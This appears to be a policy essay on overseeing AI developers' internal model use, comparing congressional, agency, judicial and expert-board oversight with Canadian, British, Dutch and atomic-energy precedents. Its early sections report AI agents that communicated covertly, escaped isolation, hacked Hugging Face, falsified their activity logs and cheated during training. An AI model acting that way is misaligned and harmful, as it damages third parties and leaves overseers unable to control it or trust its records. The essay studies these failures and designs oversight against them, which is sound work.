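OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble three times before the attack. In its report, the company concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" the signs, though no court has tested that claim.

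### How long each seat took

Executive officials knew about the intrusion before the other outsiders did. Hugging Face said on July 16 that it had reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI had also informed law enforcement and other authorities by July 23, its spokesperson said in Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*. The FBI declined to comment for Combs's *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (2026), so voters could not tell whether anyone in government was acting on these reports.

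The public first heard of a federal enforcement action on day 81, when a senior official confirmed an industry-wide investigation by the Federal Trade Commission, according to CNA's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*. The investigation must have begun earlier, but outsiders could not have known when. By then the government was also a victim. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About 'Misaligned' AI Model Activity* cites newspaper reports that OpenAI's models had affected the Commerce Department, the Education Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission in other incidents.

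No expert board had authority over OpenAI, so the nearest substitute was the team from METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI risks. The team arrived eight days after OpenAI's announcement, sooner than any official body is known to have gained access. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited the team back twice after the team asked for more data, extending the visits to six days in total.

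OpenAI also did not let the team examine the May warnings, the company's own investigation or its planned fixes, and it could redact anything not already public except the basic terms of the visit. The two reports came out on the same day, OpenAI's at 37 pages and the outsiders' at 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The outsiders' report explains the agents' behavior in great detail but barely covers the managers'. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has since called for companies to log such incidents and for independent researchers to investigate the worst of them or at least review the company's findings.

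California's reporting law did not help. Jonathan Snow of the state's Office of Emergency Services told the August hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why that was arguably correct. Most of the law's categories require actual harm. The category for deception requires a material increase in the risk of catastrophe, which is hard to show for a breach that hurt nobody and cost little.

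They noted in July that nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The METR and Redwood team later found that agents had falsified parts of their own activity records in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. Snow gave his answer 16 days before that finding became public. It might not have changed his answer, but it illustrates Arnold and Llerena's main complaint that an official can't decide whether the law entitles him to the details of an incident without already having them.

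Congress took 60 days to begin a formal inquiry, through a subcommittee on disaster management chaired by Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican. He sent OpenAI 16 questions and asked for documents by October 1, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents*. He wrote that the outside investigators had been unable to query the research model, which was involved in 95 percent of the agents' attack activity, and that OpenAI had redacted "many important details" about it (MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*).

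Chris Van Hollen separately asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies enough information to assess its models. OpenAI's spokesperson answered both senators by pointing to its already published report (Associated Press, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach*, 2026). METR's president testified at Hawley's hearing, which ended without agreement on what to do next (Krishnan, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*, 2026). Democrats who want to compel answers will gain subpoena power on January 3, 2027, which is day 176 (Hendrix and Jackson, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, 2026).

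Judges had nothing to decide until someone sued. In November, four advocacy groups asked a San Francisco court for an injunction against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). California's own suit, filed in the same court, accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community at large. OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major lab has found (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court had ruled on the claims when IBTimes UK published *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

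According to the state's suit, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These were the company's own reports, not confirmed attacks, but a state lawyer with subpoena power has already made public a figure that the invited experts had not published. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would matter far more than the fines, which would be small. California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so if a judge counted 80 violations against each of the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000.

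No outsider is known to have ordered OpenAI to stop anything before it shut down the research model itself on day 14.

### If an overseer had been inside from May

Suppose instead that each of the four overseers had confidential access from May 26. The best chance to prevent the attack came between July 5 and July 7, when OpenAI knew that agents had taken over part of its systems but it had not yet restarted its hacking tests. An overseer would have had two days to learn of the takeover, understand it and act.

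OpenAI's report says the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not realize at the time that the message board existed or understand why the agents' messages mattered. Lower-level staff had seen the board, so an overseer would have needed to read the alerts directly and talk to the people who handled them, rather than rely on a briefing from senior managers. A senator or a judge is unlikely to do this on a holiday weekend.

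An agency with inspectors on site and the power to order a halt would have had the best chance. It could have kept the tests suspended until its own engineers had tried to get around OpenAI's repairs. An expert board with a resident inspector might have noticed the problem just as early, but its members would have had to meet before ordering a halt, if they had that power. A court could have reviewed the agency's halt within days, but it could not have started the process because nobody would have applied to it.

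A committee would probably have been too late to stop the attack. It would have been much more useful afterward, because it could have asked what the managers knew in May and why they resumed testing. The invited experts had agreed not to investigate those questions. With access from the start, the committee's staff could have begun investigating on July 20 instead of waiting for the published reports.

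Even the best-placed overseer might have let the tests continue. On June 27, OpenAI's own staff found the message board, connected it to the hacking tests and decided that the tests could go on. An outside inspector who knew the systems less well would have needed a lot of confidence to overrule them. A rule agreed in advance, such as stopping work whenever a model reaches the internet without permission, would make that easier. That rule would have applied in May. It might also have applied dozens of times since, if many of the 80 or so losses of control involved the internet, and an overseer who keeps stopping harmless work will come under pressure to ignore violations.

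The volume of evidence would have been another obstacle. OpenAI's tests launched tens of thousands of agents, and the METR and Redwood team had to rely on other AI systems, which it described as often unreliable, to do much of the reading. The team used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free. A government overseer without its own budget for this would depend on the company it was overseeing to provide the computing.

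### A model kept for research

On September 28, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI was shelving the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters' account of the story, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. OpenAI would reportedly use Astra's base model for further training. A base model is what the first and largest stage of training produces, before the developer teaches the model how to behave.

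Shelving the release was probably the cautious choice, but it also meant that most of the people who might have checked the model no longer could. The federal government's voluntary 30-day review no longer applied, and there would be no customers to complain. Congress had no right to be told. California's emergency office might read about it in OpenAI's next summary of risks from internal use, up to three months later, if OpenAI judged it worth including. Voters learned of the decision because someone told a newspaper.

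Suppose OpenAI's staff also kept using the finished model for their own research. An overseer would then have to determine whether the model is safe to use inside the company and whether its successor will inherit the fault.

The answer to the second question depends on where the fault came from. In its report on Hugging Face, OpenAI says that later training shapes much of a model's behavior. If that training caused the problem, reusing the base model could be sensible. But OpenAI also found that cheating had increased over the training runs behind the Hugging Face models, and that in at least one case the training had rewarded it. Repeating the same kind of training on the same base could produce the same fault. After the breach, OpenAI stopped work on both the research model and the models derived from it, so it has treated derived models as suspect before.

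Only engineers could settle this, by reading the training records and retraining small versions of the model to see when the fault appears. That would take weeks, but they could have that time because no attack is under way. A standing expert board would suit the job well because it could follow the base model from one version to the next. An agency could run the same experiments if it was not itself waiting for the next model. Embedded evaluators might hear of such a decision sooner than the board or the agency, but could not report it without OpenAI's consent.

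Finding a standard is harder than finding the engineers, because no federal law sets out when a company may internally use a model that is too unreliable to release. A court could check whether OpenAI had followed its own safety rules, but a company can always pass that test by writing weak rules. Congress could set a stricter standard, under which a model that failed a pre-release safety test could not get new permissions or train a successor until an outside engineer had established why it failed. This would delay some research, including research that might make models safer. Legislators should decide how much delay to accept, and a committee would write a better rule if it had first seen a few such cases in confidence.

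But the rule should not depend on whether the developer cancels a release. If cancelling triggered an inspection and releasing did not, a company with doubts about its model would have a reason to release it.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The government might also be the developer's partner, or the party most likely to misuse its models. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began over a contract. The military already used Anthropic's models on classified networks and wanted the right to use them for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons.

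On February 27, 2026, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an enemy might sabotage American systems. Anthropic sued on March 9 in two courts, because the Pentagon relied on two different laws. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public stand. On April 8, three judges of the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation under the other law. They were reluctant to interfere in how the military obtained AI during a war to prevent what was mainly one company's financial loss.

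The California court acted in 17 days, much less time than Congress took to write to OpenAI about Hugging Face. Judge Lin could move quickly because Anthropic knew exactly what the government had done to it, had good lawyers and wanted to fight. The appeals court's reluctance shows how much weaker judges can become when the government cites a war.

Neither court was examining secret work. Suppose a developer had accepted the Pentagon's terms, and officials later used its models to search Americans' private messages illegally. The company would not want to sue its customer, and the people whose messages officials had read would not know. A court can protect a developer well when it is fighting the government, but when the two are cooperating, the court may never hear of the case unless the law requires officials to apply to it first, as they must for wiretaps.

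An executive agency would be the worst choice here. Its inspectors would report to the president whose officials were breaking the law, and after the dismissals of 2025 an inspector general would have good reason to fear for his job. If the agency could hold up a model on safety grounds, a president could also use that power to punish a company that had refused him something. The reasons would be secret, whereas Anthropic knew why the Pentagon was angry with it.

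A board would do little better if the president could dismiss its members or delay their clearances. An advisory board that worked for Congress would be harder to silence, but it would still need the executive's permission to see military programs.

That leaves the two intelligence committees of Congress, which already have a right to be informed and whose members the president cannot dismiss. They are far from reliable, because a president can try to confine knowledge of a program to the Gang of Eight, and a chairman from his own party may not press for more. The other party will run both committees from January 2027, so they should ask more questions, but an oversight system should not depend on voters always electing a divided government.

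The case for Congress gets stronger as the government's share of the work increases. Gladstone AI, a company that studies the security risks of AI, devotes a section of *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) to the oversight of a national project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The government would be the developer, so no independent company could refuse an order, as Anthropic did, or take the president to court. But Congress would be paying for the project and could cut off the money.

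That would take the votes of members outside the Gang of Eight. For a national project, the law should therefore guarantee briefings to the full committees and to engineers they choose. Congress should pass it before the project starts, while the president still needs the money.

### The four seats compared

The table assumes that Congress has given each seat a standing right to see developers' internal work, which no federal body has today.

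| Seat | Accountability | Competence | Independence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional committee | Good, if it tells voters what it examined and how members voted | Poor, unless each member can bring an engineer with a clearance | Good against a president of the other party, if members can resist the industry's campaign money | Slow, unless developers must notify it without being asked |
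| Executive agency | Fair, if it must publish what it reviewed and decided | Good, if Congress pays for engineers and computing | Fair against the developer, as long as the government is not its partner; poor against the president | Fastest, if it has inspectors on site and can order a halt |
| Court | Poor, unless judges can publish summaries of their own rulings | Good on law; poor on AI unless engineers on both sides contest the facts | Best against the president, if judges do not simply defer on national security | Days or weeks, but only once somebody applies |
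| Expert board | Poor, unless it publishes its votes and dissents | Best, if members serve full-time and staff can run their own tests | Fair, if it only advises and works for Congress; poor if it gives orders, because the president can dismiss its members | Quick to notice trouble if it has resident inspectors; slow to decide unless one member can act alone |

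## Dividing the work among several bodies

None of the four kinds of overseer passes every test, but Congress can choose more than one. Canada, Britain and the Netherlands each divide the oversight of their intelligence agencies among several bodies. In all three, a minister needs independent approval before the agencies may use some of their most intrusive powers, and other people later review what the agencies did. The United States also divided oversight of atomic energy among several bodies after 1946, but abandoned that arrangement in the 1970s.

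| | Canada | Britain | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves in advance | The Intelligence Commissioner, a retired judge | Judicial commissioners, who are current or former senior judges | The TIB, a board of two judges and a technical expert |
| Reviews afterward | NSIRA, an expert agency, and NSICOP, a committee of parliamentarians | The judicial commissioners' inspectors and a committee of parliamentarians | The CTIVD, an expert committee |
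| Informs the public | All three publish reports, and the commissioner publishes his decisions | Both publish reports after the prime minister has cleared them | Both publish reports |
| Supplies technical advice | NSIRA's staff | A Technology Advisory Panel | The TIB's technical member and the CTIVD's staff |

### Canada's three overseers

Before 2019, Canada had a separate reviewer for each of its two main intelligence agencies, the Canadian Security Intelligence Service and the Communications Security Establishment, which intercepts foreign communications. Neither reviewer could follow an operation from one agency into the other. Parliament then created the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency, which can examine national security work anywhere in the federal government, and an Intelligence Commissioner to approve some of that work in advance.

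The commissioner decides whether the agencies may do certain things that would otherwise break Canadian law or intrude on Canadians' privacy. A minister, or sometimes the head of CSIS, first authorizes the activity and gives written reasons. The commissioner has up to 30 days to decide whether those reasons are reasonable, and the agency must wait for his approval. In 2025, he approved 13 authorizations in full and one in part, according to the *2025 Annual Report of the Intelligence Commissioner* (2026). The part he refused would have let people working for CSIS commit a new class of normally illegal acts. The minister had repeated the law's limits on such acts without explaining how the new ones would stay within them.

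The commissioner publishes every decision with the secrets removed, and he notes in later decisions whether the agencies have dealt with his concerns. CSE used to tell its minister that it "may" pick up information about Canadians by accident. After the commissioner objected, CSE changed the word to "will". A developer would find it harder to ignore a warning about its monitoring if the overseer reported in the next public decision that the developer had not replied.

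But the commissioner works part-time and mostly sees the file the minister saw, except for any record of confidential Cabinet discussions. The agencies also choose which technical briefings he needs. If they leave something out of the file, he and the minister will probably both miss it.

NSIRA has a better chance of catching omissions because its staff examine the agencies' operations directly. In one case, CFJC Today reports, NSIRA found that the head of CSIS had sent the minister a list of 22 breaches of Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms without enough detail for the minister to judge how serious the unlawful activity was. But NSIRA cannot order an agency to stop. It completed nine reviews in 2024 and made 45 recommendations, according to the *National Security and Intelligence Review Agency Annual Report 2024* (2025). The commissioner sends NSIRA all his decisions, and in 2025 he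 received the relevant parts of four of its secret reports.

The National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians (NSICOP) looks more at whether the agencies are effective. It depends heavily on the prime minister, who appoints its members and can make it remove secrets from its reports. The 2017 law that created it also removed the immunity its members would normally have, as parliamentarians, if they revealed a secret in debate. Members who hope to join the Cabinet have a reason not to embarrass it. NSICOP's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) records that its chairman and another member, Darren Fisher, left in December 2024 to become ministers. Fisher has since returned as chairman.

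Elections also interrupt the committee's work. Every appointment ended when Parliament dissolved in March 2025, and the new committee met only ten times that year, according to NSICOP's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). NSICOP's *The Committee’s 2024 activities* reports 40 meetings the year before. NSIRA, which has no members of Parliament, continues to work during elections.

Canada's worst disputes have been over documents. NSICOP's *The Committee’s 2023 activities* reports that the prime minister let the committee see four confidential Cabinet documents that year for a study of foreign interference, but that departments withheld more than a thousand others in whole or in part. The committee suspected that some departments were misusing the exemption for Cabinet secrets. The government responded in a 2024 debate that Parliament itself had written the exemption into the law (openparliament.ca,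 2024). According to CTV News' *Top-secret security committee reports challenges accessing information from government*, the committee has sometimes found out what departments were hiding only by reading the news.

Neither reviewer has an independent judge to settle these disputes. NSIRA takes its complaints to senior officials and then to the minister, with mixed results. Small practical changes have helped. The government has begun telling NSICOP which documents it is withholding and why, and some agencies have set up separate computer systems for NSIRA's analysts, according to CKPG Today's *Watchdog’s relations with spy community ‘particularly strained’ over last year* (2023). NSICOP reported that no minister refused it information on national security grounds in 2025, but this does not account for claims of Cabinet secrecy. Parliament's review of NSICOP's powers, which could settle the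 matter, was three years overdue by then.

An American law on AI should name a judge to settle disputes over access and set a deadline. Otherwise, a developer's lawyers could prolong disputes over trade secrets, as Canadian departments have done over Cabinet secrets.

### Britain's double lock

British ministers issue warrants for interception and hacking, but a warrant normally takes effect only after a judicial commissioner approves it. People call this the "double lock". In an emergency, the minister's warrant takes effect immediately and a commissioner has three working days to approve or refuse it. If a commissioner refuses a warrant, the minister can ask the head of the commissioners to reconsider.

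The commissioners' office, IPCO, also inspects the agencies and police forces that use these powers. It carried out 393 inspections in 2024, according to its *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025). Its inspectors can check whether an agency did what it told the judge it would do, and FISA judges have no such inspectors. But if an IPCO inspector finds that a judge approved a warrant on bad information, reporting it will embarrass the inspector's own office.

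A minister who controls an oversight body's budget can limit how much its inspectors see, even if the law guarantees its judges' independence. The Home Secretary funds IPCO and is one of the ministers whose warrants its judges review. IPCO received £15.31 million for 2025–26, about 4 percent less than the year before, although it had taken on eight new duties since 2017 without extra funding. It warned that more cuts could mean fewer or shallower inspections.

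In 2023 the Foreign Secretary denied the office certain documents, the first time it had been refused access. The head commissioner challenged the decision but did not get the documents until September 2024, after a change of government, a delay that would be far too long for overseeing AI.

The commissioners can take technical questions to the Technology Advisory Panel, a group of six experts, according to Computer Weekly. The panel has written them a plain explanation of cloud computing and, more recently, a framework for assessing AI models used in surveillance. IPCO (2025) stressed that the framework does not replace the legal test of whether an intrusion is proportionate. This arrangement is sensible because judges still make the legal decision but get technical advice from someone other than the agency that wants the warrant. However, six advisers cannot study many individual warrants.

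Parliament has its own Intelligence and Security Committee, with nine members from both houses. Its procedure for removing secrets from reports is worth copying. An agency has to show how publication would do damage, and if the committee still disagrees, the agency's head must appear in person to argue the case. Asterisks mark each deletion, so readers know where something is missing. But the prime minister has the final say, and the process can be slow. The committee's *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025) says a report on foreign partnerships was published more than two years after the committee finished taking evidence, and blames delays by the government.

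Britain had no Intelligence and Security Committee for 200 days in 2024, from the dissolution of Parliament on May 30 until December 16. Even when the committee exists, it cannot properly examine some intelligence work, because ministers have moved that work into departments that the committee's agreement with the prime minister doesn't cover. Splitting oversight by department creates this risk, because officials can move an activity outside an overseer's remit without meaning to hide it.

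The committee has also struggled to control its own office. The Cabinet Office, parts of which it oversees, controlled the committee's staff and resources, as the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament (2025) complained. The committee welcomed a temporary increase in staff in December 2025 (Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament (2025), *ISC Annual Report 2023–2025 Press Notice*), but a former chairman was still raising its independence with ministers two months later (Lewis (2026), in *Cabinet Office*). Parliament did more for the judges, passing a law in 2024 that provided for deputies to the head commissioner and for temporary judicial commissioners (*Explanatory Notes to the Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024* (2024)).

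### An engineer with a vote

The Netherlands went further than Britain and gave a technical expert a vote. Since 2018, a Dutch minister who wants the intelligence services to hack a computer or tap a cable has needed approval from the TIB, a three-member board that includes the expert and whose refusals are binding. A second body, the CTIVD, then checks how the services used their powers. Its staff can search the services' computer systems directly, and it publishes its reports except for the secret parts, which go in separate annexes. Party leaders in parliament also receive secret briefings.

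The technical seat matters because legal questions about hacking often depend on engineering. To decide whether a hack is proportionate, the board has to know whether it could damage the computers of people who are not suspects. A British judge can ask the panel about this, but the Dutch expert reads the request and can help refuse it.

The services complained that the TIB was too strict and too slow for investigations of foreign hackers, who may move to a different server within hours. They also disagreed with the TIB about how narrowly they had to target bulk cable interception. Nobody could appeal a refusal, so a minister could only rewrite the request and submit it again.

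A temporary law changed this in July 2024 for investigations of countries with offensive hacking programs. The services can now follow a target to a new server without new approval from the TIB. The CTIVD monitors the operation as it happens and can order the services to stop, and ministers can appeal to the country's highest administrative court. Bert Hubert, a software developer who held the TIB's technical seat, resigned in 2022 in protest at the planned law, which removed much of the technical review he was responsible for.

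Internal deployment raises the same difficulty, because a developer may retrain a model every week. An overseer could approve the model's main permissions once, then watch it continuously, with the power to stop it. Hubert's objection would apply here too. Continuous supervision is weaker than prior approval unless the supervisor has enough engineers to notice a problem before it does harm.

### Atomic energy after 1946

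American atomic energy is the nearest historical case to secret AI, since it was a dangerous new technology that few outsiders understood. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put it under a five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The commission came to act as developer, promoter and regulator, since it ran the weapons laboratories and, after 1954, both encouraged companies to build nuclear reactors and licensed those reactors.

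Congress oversaw the commission through the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had nine senators and nine representatives. Most joint committees can only study a subject, but this one could send bills to both chambers, and it had almost complete control of atomic legislation. The commission had to keep the committee fully informed. Some members stayed for decades and learned the subject well. Chet Holifield of California served from the committee's creation until he retired in 1974. Having no rivals in Congress spared the committee fights over jurisdiction, but it also meant no other committee was in a position to correct its mistakes.

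Scientists advised the commission through a General Advisory Committee, whose first chairman was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of the Los Alamos laboratory. In October 1949, the members present unanimously opposed an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the Joint Committee, wanted the bomb, and in January 1950 President Harry Truman ordered work on it to continue. Truman was entitled to overrule the scientists on a political decision. But in 1954, the commission revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance after a hearing in which his opposition to the bomb was among the charges. William Borden, formerly the Joint Committee's staff director, had prompted the case by writing to the FBI. The government voided the decision in 2022, long after Oppenheimer's death. An AI expert would be similarly exposed if an agency that disliked their advice also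 controlled their clearance.

A second group of experts advised the commission on reactor safety. In 1956, they warned that they lacked the information to be sure a reactor planned near Detroit would be safe. The commission allowed construction anyway and kept the warning from the public. Congress learned of the warning because a commissioner, Thomas Murray, disclosed it. The Joint Committee's chairman, Clinton Anderson of New Mexico, was furious, and in 1957 Congress required the experts to review every application for a power reactor and to publish their reports. Part of the Detroit reactor's core melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt.

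The arrangement worked best in this case. Experts found a problem, an insider told Congress, and legislators made the experts' advice public. However, the commission and the Joint Committee usually shared the goal of expanding nuclear power. Public trust fell in the early 1970s as more people worried about radiation and accidents. In hearings that began in 1972, engineers from the commission's own laboratories questioned whether reactors' emergency cooling systems would work. Congress split the commission in 1974, giving regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

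The Joint Committee lost its powers in 1977, and Congress abolished it later that year. Critics thought it protected the nuclear industry, other committees wanted a share of energy policy after the oil crisis, and several of its most powerful members had retired. An AI committee with the same exclusive powers could learn the subject quickly, but Congress should let at least one other committee see its secret reports in case the AI committee comes to favor the industry too much.

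### What a second overseer adds

A second overseer is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose each of two overseers misses 30 percent of a developer's serious problems. If their misses are independent, the chance that both miss a given problem is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, or 9 percent. If both rely entirely on the same company briefing and miss whatever it leaves out, together they miss the same 30 percent that either would miss alone.

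Most real cases would fall in between. Suppose the briefing leaves out 20 percent of the problems, and each overseer independently misses 12.5 percent of the rest. Each overseer alone then misses 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125, or 30 percent, the same as before. The share that both miss is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125², or about 21 percent. The table shows the result of adding a third overseer of the same kind.

| Number of overseers | Separate evidence | Partly shared evidence | Same briefing, same misses |
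|---|---|---|---|
| One | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Two | 9% | 21% | 30% |
| Three | 2.7% | 20% | 30% |

Suppose two overseers read the same briefing, each misses 30 percent of problems, and both miss the same 21 percent. Adding a third who reads that briefing would barely help, but adding one who has separate evidence and also misses 30 percent would cut the share that everyone misses to about 6 percent. These percentages are invented, but the advantage of separate evidence doesn't depend on them.

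A British case shows how several bodies can make the same mistake. MI5, the domestic intelligence service, told both the High Court and a specialist surveillance tribunal that it had kept to its policy of never confirming or denying whether a certain man was its agent. In fact, an MI5 officer had told a BBC reporter that the man was an agent. Neither court had its own source inside MI5, and the judges found out because the reporter had kept records of the calls with the officer.

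For AI, separate evidence would mean that one overseer reads the original activity records while another interviews staff or tests the model. Even then, their mistakes could overlap. Two overseers who use the same AI system to search millions of records may miss whatever it misses, and two teams that hire from the same few companies may share assumptions.

The number of overseers needed to stop the work also matters. If either of two independent overseers can stop it, dangerous work continues only when both miss the problem, which happens 9 percent of the time in the first example. If both must agree to a halt, dangerous work continues whenever either misses the problem, which is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51 percent of the time. However, letting either one stop the work also means more harmless work is stopped. If each wrongly stops 10 percent of harmless work, together they stop 19 percent of it.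 Letting one official order a quick halt, followed by an early review, would catch more problems and limit the harm from a mistaken halt.

### A combined design for AI

Congress could divide AI oversight among the four seats by task:

1. Resident experts, like the inspectors at nuclear weapons sites, would work inside each big developer. They would read alerts and activity records, test the models and talk to staff. If they found a serious problem, they would warn the agency and the committee on the same day.
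2. An executive agency would decide whether to order a halt. An official on duty could order one at any hour, for up to seven days.
3. A judge would hear from the agency, the developer and the experts within those seven days, much as a FISA judge reviews an emergency wiretap, and would either confirm the order for a fixed period or lift it.
4. A congressional committee would receive every warning, order and ruling. Within 30 days, it would tell the public that a halt had happened, how long it had lasted and what the judge had decided.

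The experts should work for an advisory board that answers to Congress. Since they would only inspect and report, Congress would have a better chance of protecting them from dismissal by the president. They should give their records directly to the judge, so the judge does not depend on a summary from the agency or the developer.

The agency is the weakest point, because the president can dismiss its head and might want to protect a favored company. If the agency did not act, a judge would have no order to review. Congress probably could not let the experts sue the developer themselves either, because the Supreme Court treats suing private parties as executive power. Instead, an agency that decided not to act on a warning should have to send the committee its reasons within two days, signed by the official responsible. That would not stop the developer, but committee members could question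 the official while there was still time to change the decision.

If the agency had suspended OpenAI's hacking tests after the alert of July 5, its order could have lasted until July 12, a day after the attack on Hugging Face began. But OpenAI might have told a judge on July 8 that it had already shut down the service its agents had taken over. A judge who accepted this without asking the experts to test the repairs could have lifted the suspension before the attack began.

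If the agency and the judge each had to be convinced separately that a model was dangerous, many dangerous models would not be halted. The judge could instead ask whether the agency had reasonable grounds, which is close to what Canada's commissioner asks of ministers. This would keep more justified halts in place, but it would give the developer less protection against a hostile president. Congress could use the reasonable-grounds standard for the first two weeks and a stricter one for any extension.

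### How the parts could fail together

Dividing oversight by task should leave fewer gaps than dividing it by subject. If one body watched for hacking and another for risks from automated research, a model that did both might be overseen by neither. The resident experts should therefore oversee every internal use of a developer's models, including models already on sale. The law should also let them follow work that the developer moves to a contractor or a foreign subsidiary. Otherwise they could miss it, just as the British committee lost track of work that moved between departments.

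More bodies can also mean more delay. If four bodies worked in turn and each took three days, it would take 12 days to halt the work. In this design, only the experts and one official have to act before the work stops. Everyone else gets the warning at the same time and does their work during the halt. The committee should be able to start asking questions without the agency's permission, and the agency should not wait for the committee's opinion.

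The risk of leaks grows with the number of people who know a secret. If each person had an independent 1 percent chance of leaking in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10 percent with 10 people and about 39 percent with 50. The real figure is unknown. The bodies do not all need the same secrets, so fewer people would have to know each one. The experts could examine training methods without taking copies out of the building. The committee would usually need to know what a model did and who approved it, but not how to build one. It should be able to get more detail when it has a reason to doubt the experts.

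Several overseers can also blame one another. After an accident, the experts could say they had warned the agency, and the agency could reply that the warning was vague. The judge could blame the evidence, and the committee could say it was told too late. The best protection is a record of each warning and decision, with the time and the name of the person responsible. The committee should publish as much of that record as it safely can, including its own part. Voters should be able to find out, for example, if committee members received a warning and did nothing for a month.
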